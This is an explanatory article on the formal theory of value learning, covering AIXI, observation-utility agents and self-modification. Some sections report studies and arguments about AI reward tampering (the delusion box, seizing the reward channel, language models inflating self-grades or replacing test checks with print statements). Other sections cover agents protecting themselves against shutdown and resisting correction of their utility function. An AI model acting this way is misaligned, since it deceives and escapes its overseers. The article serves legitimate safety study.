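# Value learning as a formal decision problem: utility functions over histories and choice under uncertainty about utility functions

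## How is an agent described as a cycle of actions and observations?

Value learning is the problem of building an artificial agent that learns what its designers want and acts on it, instead of pursuing a goal they specified in full beforehand. A full specification is easy for some tasks, such as chess, where a program needs one number for a win, another for a loss, and zero for every move in between. Nobody has a similar specification for running a hospital or looking after a household. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls the direct coding of values "a very challenging task" in which mistakes could have strong negative consequences, and reports the proposal that agents should learn values during their development, somewhat as children do.

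Instead of a written goal, an agent is usually given a reward, a number that it receives at intervals and tries to maximise in total. This line of theory starts from the objection, made in Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), that such an agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, which does not match human goals. One alternative is to let the agent be unsure of its own values. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might be, and to each set of values that might be correct in such a world, and picks the action with the highest expected value. The objection and the alternative are both claims about what an ideal agent would choose, so checking them requires an exact account of what the agent receives, what it can do and how it decides.

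### The cycle and its notation

The standard account divides the world into an agent and an environment, and time into cycles numbered k = 1, 2, …, m, where m is the agent's lifespan. In cycle k the agent sends an action a_k to the environment. The environment responds with a percept x_k, and cycle k+1 begins.

A percept is everything the agent receives in one cycle. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), an action might be the movement of a limb, and the percept consists of an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a real-valued reward r_k. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) keeps the cycle but makes the reward optional, which allows for agents that have goals but receive no reward.

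The interaction history h is the sequence of actions and percepts in the order they occurred, a_1 x_1 a_2 x_2 and so on, ending with a_m x_m when the history is complete. The agent remembers all of it. Much of the practical work on reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's present state, whether or not the agent can see it, contains everything relevant to what comes next. The history-based account requires only that a percept not depend on actions the agent has yet to take. The next percept may depend on anything in the past, and the environment may have an internal state that the agent never sees.

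Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has in mind an agent that lives for about 2^32 cycles and has about 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept. At that scale practically no situation occurs twice, so the agent cannot simply count how often an action worked in the same situation before. Hutter still assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that the rewards and the lifetime m have upper limits, so that every average and maximum in the theory exists.

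A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a policy maps each history to a single action, while Aslanides's thesis *AIXIjs* (2016) lets it return a probability distribution over actions. The difference is small for an agent that maximises an expectation, because choosing randomly among actions never gives a higher expected value than the best single action. More importantly, a policy covers histories that never occur. Unlike a plain list of planned actions, it specifies what the agent would do after a disappointing percept as well as after a pleasing one.

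### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. Here the outcomes are complete histories, and for the moment the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards. The agent cannot choose a history outright, since the environment supplies half of it, so it has to compare actions by the average utility they lead to, with each history weighted by its probability:

expected utility of a_k = Σ_h P(h | history so far, a_k) × (utility of h)

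The symbol Σ_h denotes a sum over all complete histories h. P(h | history so far, a_k) is the probability that the complete history will be h, given what has already happened, the action a_k that the agent now takes, and the policy it will follow afterwards.

For each history and next action, the agent assigns a probability to every percept that might follow, and multiplying these probabilities along a history gives the probability of the whole history. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an example in which the environment produces the percept 1 with probability 0.8 and the percept 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. A history with the percepts 1, 0, 1 then has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The product has no factors for the actions because the agent supplies them as inputs. A history whose later actions differ from those the policy would pick has probability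 zero.

Aslanides justifies using the average, rather than the best or worst case, by appealing to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem states that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. It gives no reason to think that this function is a sum of rewards, which is a further choice by the designer. Wyeth and Hutter accordingly treat the reward sum as one of many possible utility functions over histories.

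The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it computes percept probabilities from a list of candidate environments, each starting with a weight equal to its prior probability. The predicted probability of a percept is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions. When the percept arrives, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to this percept and dividing by the average prediction. Candidates that gave the percept a higher probability than the average gain weight, and a candidate that gave it probability zero has weight zero from then on.

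### AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, and most of the papers on this subject define their own agents by changing something in it. Its list of candidates contains every environment that a computer program can describe. No computer can carry out the resulting rule exactly, so AIXI serves as a definition and not as a design. In the letters used here, with T for a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), the action in cycle k is

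a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{x_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : T(q, a_1…a_m) = x_1…x_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

where "arg max" means the action for which the expression after it is largest.

The rightmost sum in the formula runs over all programs q that output exactly the percepts x_1 to x_m when T runs them on the actions a_1 to a_m. Each program has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program has weight 1/1024 and each further bit halves the weight. Hutter traces this rule to Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. The agent needs no separate learning step, because the sum excludes any program that disagrees with the percepts received so far. Every q is deterministic, but the sum also covers random environments, because a random environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

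The total reward from now until the end of life appears before this sum. The rest is planning, in which the agent alternates between averaging over the percepts it might receive and maximising over the actions it might take, in the order they will happen. Chess programs similarly alternate between their own best move and the opponent's best reply, but here chance takes the place of the opponent. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* calls this alternation the expectimax operation.

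### A two-cycle tree, worked from the leaves

In a small invented example, an agent lives for two cycles. In each cycle it takes action A or B and receives a percept of 0 or 1, which is also its reward. There are two possible environments, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. Action A yields 1 with probability 0.6 in both environments. Action B always yields 1 in one environment and always yields 0 in the other.

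The tree's leaves are the 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 complete histories, each with a total reward of 0, 1 or 2. Starting from these totals, the agent takes each of the four histories possible after one cycle, works out the expected total for each second action, and keeps the larger.

| After cycle 1 | Expected total if a_2 = A | Expected total if a_2 = B | Choice and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 1 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | A, 1.6 |
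| A, then 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | A, 0.6 |
| B, then 1 | 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 | 1 × 2 = 2.0 | B, 2.0 |
| B, then 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 1 × 0 = 0 | A, 0.6 |

In the rows that begin with B, the agent has seen what B does, so Bayes' rule puts all the weight on one environment. In the rows that begin with A, it has learned nothing about B, so the odds are still even.

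One step earlier, the agent averages these values over the first percept. Starting with A has a value of 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2, and starting with B has a value of 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.3. So the agent takes B, although B has the lower expected reward in the first cycle (0.5 against 0.6). B has the higher total value because the agent can use what it learns from trying it. If B gives a reward, the agent can choose it again, and if not, it switches to A. The calculation already includes the value of this information, so it needs no separate term for curiosity.

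The order of averaging and maximising matters here. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, its best choice would be A twice, worth 1.2, compared with 1.1 for one of each and 1.0 for B twice. It can achieve 1.3 only because it chooses a_2 after observing x_1.

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) gives a second way to get the same answer, without a tree. This method computes the total reward each policy would earn in each environment, averages those totals using the probabilities of the environments, and takes the policy with the highest average. The policy "B first, then B again after a 1 and A after a 0" earns 2 where B is rewarded and an expected 0.6 where it is not, which averages to 1.3. The policy "always A" earns an expected 1.2 in both. Hutter states as a theorem in the 2003 paper that the policy form and the step-by-step form always give the same actions.

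The agent's choice depends heavily on the prior. Suppose that the weights come from program length, as in AIXI, and that the environment in which B pays takes one more bit to describe. The probability of that environment falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Starting with B is now worth 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.6, or about 1.07, against 1.2 for A. The agent takes A, learns nothing about B from the result, takes A again, and so never tries B. With four cycles, it would try B first, because that is worth about 2.53 and taking A throughout is worth 2.4.

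Program length depends on the choice of the machine T. Hutter expected this choice to matter little, but Aslanides reports a later result by Jan Leike and Hutter that gives reason to think it matters. For any computable policy, one can construct a prior that gives every environment some weight and still makes the agent follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold. Aslanides also reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that, in some environments, AIXI permanently falls short of the best achievable value, because at some point it calculates that exploring further would lower its expected value. The main claim of Hutter's 2003 paper, offered without proof, was that AIXI is universally optimal. In the strong sense, that claim has not held up. AIXI is still a good reference model because every term in it is defined, but it is ideal only in the sense that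 it makes the best choice according to its own prior, which may be a poor one.

### An agent outside its world

Hutter's 2003 paper models the agent and the environment as two separate computers joined by two tapes. One tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and the other carries percepts back. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot read or write. Aslanides calls this model "dualistic" and notes that a real agent would be embedded in its environment.

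Because the agent is separate from its environment, the environment can send it percepts but can't damage its memory or rewrite its program. Thinking also takes no time or power, every action is available in every cycle, and the agent's life ends at cycle m whatever it does. None of these conditions holds for a robot. In his 2012 overview, Hutter imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot and remarks that without a teacher at the start it would run out of battery. He describes most questions about such an embodied agent as unexplored. AIXI's candidate environments are also all computable, while AIXI is not, so none of them can contain an exact copy of AIXI. The agent therefore has no hypothesis in which it is itself an object in the world.

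The basic cycle gives an agent's actions no way to change the agent's own code. This simplification is tolerable for studying what an agent would prefer, given its beliefs, much as point masses are in mechanics. To study an agent that might alter its own code, we have to extend the cycle so that actions can change that code.

The reward, however, comes from outside the agent, as part of the percept that the environment produces. Hutter placed it there on the grounds that people will eventually be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong. But this means that the agent's actions can affect those people and whatever device transmits their judgment. Although the agent cannot change the rule by which it adds up rewards, it may be able to take control of the reward signal, which is known as wireheading.

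## Why would a reward maximiser take control of its own reward?

Suppose that the owners of a household robot send it a reward whenever they find the kitchen clean. A reward maximiser ranks histories only by the rewards in them, so the robot cleans only because cleaning leads to reward. If it found an easier or more reliable way to get the same reward, it would choose that instead. Dewey's case against reward in *Learning What to Value* is that human goals are only instrumental for a reward maximiser, so it has no reason to serve them once something else yields more reward.

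Dewey concludes that greater intelligence makes the conflict worse. A weak agent may be able to earn reward only in the way its designers intended. A more capable agent can also deceive the people who judge its work, pressure them, or tamper with the device that transmits their judgment. The designers would have to block all of these routes in advance, including those that only the agent is clever enough to find. Good behaviour in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave under the same reward scheme.

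The word "wireheading" comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which, as Hibbard recounts it, rats neglected eating in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Dewey thought that an agent that feeds itself reward would not be harmless, although the comparison with the rats suggests that it would be useless but harmless. It would still care about every reward it might receive before the end of its life, so it would keep acting to protect its position. If an agent gives itself a reward of 1 in each of 100 cycles, with a 1% risk per cycle that somebody permanently stops it, it can expect about 63 rewards. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises that to about 95, so protection is worth a great deal of effort.

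### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a formal model. They divide the environment into an inner environment, where the agent's task lies, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. In cycle k the inner environment produces a percept y_k. The box applies a function d_k to it, and the agent receives the result:

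x_k = d_k(y_k)

The agent chooses d_k as part of its action, which consists of a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, the box passes every percept through unchanged, and the agent does not know that the box exists. The box stands for any way a real agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that dispenses its reward.

Ring and Orseau then ask what four agents would do with the box. All four choose actions by maximising expected utility, as AIXI does, and differ only in what they value and when they value it.

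| Agent | Utility of a history | Cycles that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the percepts show that the goal has been reached, otherwise 0 | All, but each cycle of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicts its next percept correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number ahead, equally |
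| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the probability that the agent's prior gives to the history | One cycle, a fixed distance ahead |

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 in every cycle. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r be the average reward per cycle, below 1, that it expects without the box. In Hibbard's restatement of the argument, using the box is worth at least P, because the agent receives 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not. Not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), because the agent receives r if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not. Using the box is therefore certainly better once

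P > rP + (1 − P), which is the same as P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.8, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. With r = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.67, so an agent that is doing badly at its task uses the box at a lower P. The real threshold may well be lower, since the inequality compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If the agent expects to earn 0.8 from its task whether or not there is a box, it uses the box once P exceeds 0.8.

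The derivation does not show how P gets that high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough, and Hibbard adds that exploring can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. But an ideal agent such as AIXI may stop exploring before it finds the box. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard remarks that the arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". He also points out that the arguments do not rely on AIXI's prior, so they apply to an agent that assigns probabilities to histories in any other way.

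The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. Its designers wrote the goal into its utility function, but that function judges success from percepts, which the agent can forge. Suppose forging convincing evidence of success takes three cycles and the real work takes ten. Since each cycle of delay halves the value, the real work is worth at most 2^(−10) and the forgery at least P × 2^(−3), where P is the probability the agent assigns to the forgery working. The agent therefore forges its success once P exceeds 2^(−7), which is less than 1%. Removing the reward signal is evidently not enough to stop an agent from deceiving itself, and harder tasks increase the incentive to forge because the real work takes longer.

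The prediction-seeking agent chooses the box because it makes the future easy to predict. A predictor makes fewer mistakes in worlds to which its prior gives a higher probability. The claim "there is a box" covers many possible environments, so it has a higher prior probability than any exact description of the complicated environment behind the box. The agent therefore becomes convinced that the box exists before it learns to predict that environment. It then programs the box to output a predictable sequence and never sees the environment behind it again.

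Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeking agent, unlike the others, will not use the box "consistently". This agent assigns higher utility to histories that were improbable under its prior, because they rule out many candidate environments. Percepts that it programmed itself can reveal that the box exists but not what the inner environment behind it is like, so the agent does better by studying that environment. The argument is for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment, but Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly.

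Of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their percepts, which blinds them. The reward-seeking agent needs to falsify only its reward, a single number, and can leave the rest of its input, such as the camera image, intact. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason fully and receive information from the world. The agent needs these abilities to notice a threat to its supply of reward.

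Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, whereas designers want agents for many purposes. An agent that values only knowledge has no reason of its own to run a hospital well, for example. Hibbard instead proposes a utility function computed from the agent's learned model of its environment, which lets designers choose the agent's goals.

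### When the environment can alter the agent's code

So far the agents have been immortal and have had nothing to lose by using the box. Later in their paper, Ring and Orseau put each agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent's action now also includes a proposal for its next code, and the percept includes the code that the environment actually returns.

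They add a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 in every other cycle. They compare it with the reward-seeking agent in a special case where the environment can replace the reward-seeking agent's code only with that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and always sets the box to show a reward of 0. The reward-seeking agent sets the box to 1 as long as its code is intact, and receives 0 after a replacement. In this case its utility function is therefore the same as the survival agent's, and the two behave identically if both know their environment.

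This formalises Dewey's point about protection. Once the agent has secured its reward, all it has left to plan for is staying intact. The proof covers only the special case, but Ring and Orseau think the result holds more widely and that a learning agent would approach the same behaviour.

The need to survive affects the other agents differently. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn to the box. It might also achieve its goal without the box if that is safe enough. The prediction-seeking agent cannot see danger coming while the box hides the world from it, but it makes prediction errors when it looks at the world. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its code and becomes more timid, but Ring and Orseau argue that it does not turn into a mere survival agent, because intact code does not by itself bring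 knowledge.

### Would an advanced agent look for such a box?

Ring and Orseau give the agent a delusion box and assume that the agent has noticed it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, try to show that an advanced agent would find an equivalent by itself. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the idea in The Conversation with a different box, a magic one that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it.

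The agent's reward could be the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. All of its experience fits both hypotheses, because the two numbers have always been the same. To test them, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the hypothesis about the box, and it goes on to maximise the number that reaches the camera. Nobody ever gave a wrong reward, and the box is assumed to measure the good of the world perfectly. The problem arises only because the measurement has to reach the agent through a physical channel.

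The argument in the 2022 paper depends on six assumptions, which in plain words are these:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward follows the camera.
- An experiment to separate the two hypotheses is possible, and it looks cheap under both of them.
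- If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

The assumptions about hypotheses, learning, bias and cost explain why the agent would come to want control of the channel. The remaining two are that it could get control and that people could not prevent it. Cohen and Hutter then argue, much as Dewey did, that the agent would never finish protecting the channel, because more energy can always reduce the risk that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or human interference damages the camera. The agent would therefore compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

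The argument may not apply to some designs. An agent that has only seen chess positions might well have a strong bias against the camera hypothesis, because a world that consists of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a world with a computer that simulates one. An agent that looks only a few cycles ahead may not find the paper experiment worth running, since it has little time to benefit from the result. The argument is strongest for agents that model the physical world and plan far into the future. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term around humans.

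### Do trained systems value reward?

AIXI seeks reward by definition, because the formula that picks its actions includes the sum of rewards. A neural network trained with rewards contains no such formula. Because of this difference, Alex Turner objects in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that systems trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. In many training set-ups, a reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a robot gets a reward for picking up rubbish, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and its tendency to go after it. The robot has never tampered with its reward circuit, so training has never strengthened a tendency to do so.

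*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presents the opposite view, that tampering is the rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. A simple system may only associate reward with doing what people ask, like a bear that does a trick to get a fish. A system that understands how its own training worked could notice that every past success also coincided with a high value in a certain memory location. If it could ever write to that location, its experience would give it reason to think that doing so alone amounts to perfect performance.

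Both views are consistent with what happens in training, where completing the task also raises the stored number. They disagree about which of these a trained system will pursue when the two require different actions. Turner's objection does not affect the argument about ideal reward maximisers, which pursue the number by definition. It does mean that training a system with rewards is not enough to show that the system is a reward maximiser. The objection is weaker for a system that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another with only the score to guide it. To do well, such a system must form and test ideas about what produces the score, and training would strengthen that habit. It remains uncertain whether the system would care about the score enough to tamper with it.

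### Experiments on trained systems

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They begin with a simplified version of the delusion-box argument, set in a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a decision problem in which the agent must infer the current state from observations. One manipulative action is always available and always produces the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most r < 1 on average. A reward one cycle later counts for a fraction γ of its value now. Manipulating in every cycle is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Working honestly for one cycle and then doing whatever is best is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, so manipulating is always better. There is no P in this version, because the agent already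 knows that the manipulation works.

In the experiment, a model manipulates its reward by giving itself a high grade. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on judging whether film reviews were positive, on single-digit arithmetic, and on one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run had 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for accuracy. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

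When the Llama model graded its own summaries and the grade was its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. The average grade for summaries exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it was not. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the link to reward added roughly 0.37. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward, and close to zero or negative when it was not. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task even while it inflates its grades.

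The result shows that training a model on a signal it controls produces the behaviour the theory predicts. It can't settle the dispute over what trained systems value, because high grades would have become more common even if the model had no notion of reward. The training method makes an output more likely when its reward exceeds the recent average, and in the selfgrade condition the model was rewarded for giving itself high grades. Africa and Ting also caution that two models of this size and three tasks are limited evidence, and that larger models might not exploit their control of the signal, or might do so more subtly.

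In 2024, Denison and colleagues ran a better test, which offered models a form of tampering that training had never rewarded. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that the models did this in fewer than 1% of trials, and that neither retraining them on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated it. The review also warns that such an artificial sequence of tasks may not arise naturally. The low rate fits Turner's view, but the result shows that a system can generalise from gaming tasks to altering the reward itself. Tampering is much easier to produce on purpose. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), researchers gave a model in training write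 access to the tests that scored its code, and it learned to replace the tests' checks with print statements.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a later experiment that includes something very close to a delusion box. Language models act in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017. In one of them, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step onto a square that makes all the tomatoes look watered. Its observed reward depends on how the tomatoes look, while a hidden score counts those that are really watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden score. For one of the four models, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, both figures were 5.01.

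These numbers are weak evidence that the models were pursuing reward. The prompts gave the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions but not the goal, so a model might have stepped onto the square without identifying its purpose. In another gridworld, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. In a third, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on not resisting interruption because it misidentified the square that switches it off as an object to collect. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning in four of the gridworlds, not including the tomato one. The observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve.

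Limiting how much reward an agent can collect gives it less to gain from tampering, but may not prevent tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports a test of this with reinforcement learners that were not language models. The agents received a signal for having their needs met. They could top up this signal themselves, but its total had a provable upper limit. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked, yet in both tasks the agents met their needs and left the task unsolved. Trained agents can therefore wirehead even when theory gives them no reason to, perhaps because the signal is easier to find than the solution. A modest penalty for topping up made the agents return to the task. Such a penalty discourages one known form of tampering, whereas Dewey proposed removing reward from the agent's goal and having it value whole histories.

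## What changes when the agent values whole histories?

The proposal in *Learning What to Value*, which appeared in the proceedings of the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, leaves most of AIXI's rule alone, but the agent no longer adds up rewards. Instead, its designers give it a utility function U, which assigns a number to every complete history, and in cycle k it takes the action

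a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_h P(h | history so far, a_k) × U(h)

provided that a best action exists. Dewey calls this agent an observation-utility maximiser. U can depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions. The designers of a kitchen robot could have U count the cycles in which the camera shows a clean kitchen, subtract something for each broken plate, and ignore the owners' reward signal altogether. A reward maximiser is the special case in which U(h) is r_1 + … + r_m.

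Dewey credits the idea to Nick Hay. Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, starts from the thought that people want some variable in the world to have a good value. He calls this variable the effect. It might be the temperature of a room, or the state of the universe for the next T years. The agent does not usually observe the effect, so it has to infer it from the history. If U(e) is the utility of an effect e, the utility of a history is the average

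U(h) = Σ_e P(e | h) × U(e)

Suppose a robot has to find a pet, and its designers value a turtle at 10 and a spider at −10. If the complete history leaves a 60% chance that it found a turtle and a 40% chance that it found a spider, that history has a utility of 2. For a reward maximiser, the effect is the sequence of rewards, which the agent can read off the history. Hay points out that outside this special case, an agent can still test its predictions of percepts in every cycle, but it generally cannot test P(e | h), the probability of effect e given history h, because it never sees e. He also suggested designing agents that learn the human utility function.

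A complete history includes the agent's later actions. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best action in every later cycle, while Dewey's assigns probabilities to those actions, so his agent predicts them as it predicts everything else in the world. Suppose an agent could install a faulty update that would make it choose badly from then on. AIXI would evaluate the update as if all its later choices would still be the best ones. Dewey's agent can foresee the bad choices and count them against the update.

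An agent that predicts its own actions may reject a good plan because it underestimates its chance of finishing it. Suppose the agent can choose between a two-cycle job with a utility of 10 and a small job with a utility of 3. If it gives itself only a 20% chance of finishing the large job, starting that job has an expected utility of 2, so it takes the small one. Yet if it had started the large job, it would have finished, because finishing would by then have been its best action. AIXI avoids this mistake by assuming that it will choose the best actions later, whereas Dewey's agent avoids it only if it has a good model of itself.

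### The argument from present utility

An agent that can alter its own code could give itself a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Dewey argues that it does not have the same reason to do this as a reward maximiser has to seize its reward, because it compares histories using the U that it has at the moment of choice. An easier function would change how a later version of the agent scores its history, but the present calculation does not include that later score.

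For example, a robot might have ten cycles in which to plant trees, with each attempt succeeding with probability 0.8. Its utility function U is the number of trees it plants. In the first cycle, besides planting, the robot can replace U with a function that gives 1 for every cycle, whatever happens. It would then have no reason to plant, and we assume it would stand idle. Its history would score 10 under the new function, the highest possible total. Under U, however, replacing the function is worth only the 0.8 trees expected from the first cycle, while keeping it is worth 8, so the robot keeps U.

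The same reasoning applies to memory. If the robot replaced its record of failures with a record of ten successes, its later self would think the work was done and stop. But the robot compares the histories that would really occur, including the falsification and the idle cycles after it, and those histories contain few trees. The robot might still deceive itself by interfering with its camera, because it calculates U from its percepts.

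Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI agents would try to preserve their utility functions. Jürgen Schmidhuber reached a similar conclusion about the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Hibbard quotes him as saying that the machine must prove that a rewrite of its utility function is "useful according to the present utility function". This condition allows some rewrites. If somebody who can read the robot's code offers to plant 20 trees in return for the change, the rewrite scores 20.8 under U, and the robot accepts.

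### Three ways of scoring the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out which features of an agent the argument needs. In their model, each action has two parts: an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the agent's policy or utility function for the next cycle. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what a real agent could do, so a guarantee that holds here should also hold for agents with fewer opportunities to modify themselves. The agent's performance is its true expected utility according to its original utility function.

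Everitt and colleagues then compare three rules for valuing an action. The rules differ in which utility function scores the later cycles and which policy the agent expects to be in use during them. The last two columns show each rule applied to the tree-planting robot, without their discount on later cycles.

| Rule | Function that scores later cycles | Policy expected to act later | Keep U | Rewrite U |
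|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have then | Either | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | The one the agent will have then | 8 | 0.8 |

Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for a hedonistic agent is to always switch to a utility function that gives the maximum value to everything. In their example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A hedonistic agent uses the command, after which it has no reason to play well and may care only about preventing anyone from undoing the change.

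An ignorant agent judges by the right function but overlooks how a rewrite would change its own later behaviour. It is therefore indifferent between rewriting itself and not rewriting itself, and may ruin itself by accident. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has modified itself in this sense. Everitt and colleagues observe that agents built on the assumption that their actions cannot affect them, as AIXI is, are typically ignorant. Dewey's agent is realistic as long as it predicts its own later actions correctly, so the argument from present utility depends on the self-prediction in his formula.

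Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts also chooses optimally by the original utility function. Hibbard had proved the weaker result that an agent never changes its utility function if it changes its code only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result also covers an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily. Such an agent may still change its code, for instance to run faster, but it continues to choose equally good actions. The guarantee holds only for histories that the agent's own actions can bring about, so a later policy might be bad in situations the agent will never reach.

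The proof assumes that neither the percepts nor the original utility function depend on the modifications. The assumption about percepts excludes any environment that responds to the agent's code, including the one where a man offers 20 trees for a rewrite. The proof also assumes that the agent already knows what each modification would do. A real agent would have to learn this, and could make the ignorant agent's mistake while learning.

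Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because the realistic rule is by definition the expected utility under the original function. The result is useful mainly as a warning about the other two rules, which a designer could adopt without noticing. However, if the designers chose the wrong U, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they planned for the agent to learn by replacing U with better functions over time, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning, since every replacement looks like a loss under the present U. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility.

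### Does every behaviour maximise some utility function?

The drawback of letting U be any function of the history is that every deterministic policy, however pointless, is optimal for some U. For any such policy, we can define U to be 1 on every history in which all the actions are the ones the policy would have taken, and 0 on every other history. Following the policy is then worth exactly 1 in any environment, because the history matches the policy whatever percepts the agent receives, while a single departure from the policy makes the total 0.

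Everitt and colleagues use a version of this construction in which each cycle is worth 1 if the latest action fits the policy. They show that an agent can achieve any change of policy by changing its utility function. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah draws a more general conclusion in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He argues that if the preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are about complete histories of the universe, the theorem is not very interesting, because any behaviour would maximise expected utility for some utility function. Preferences about the state of the world at one time would rule out more behaviour, but they cannot capture everything that people care about. Whether a promise has been kept, for example, depends on the past as well as the present.

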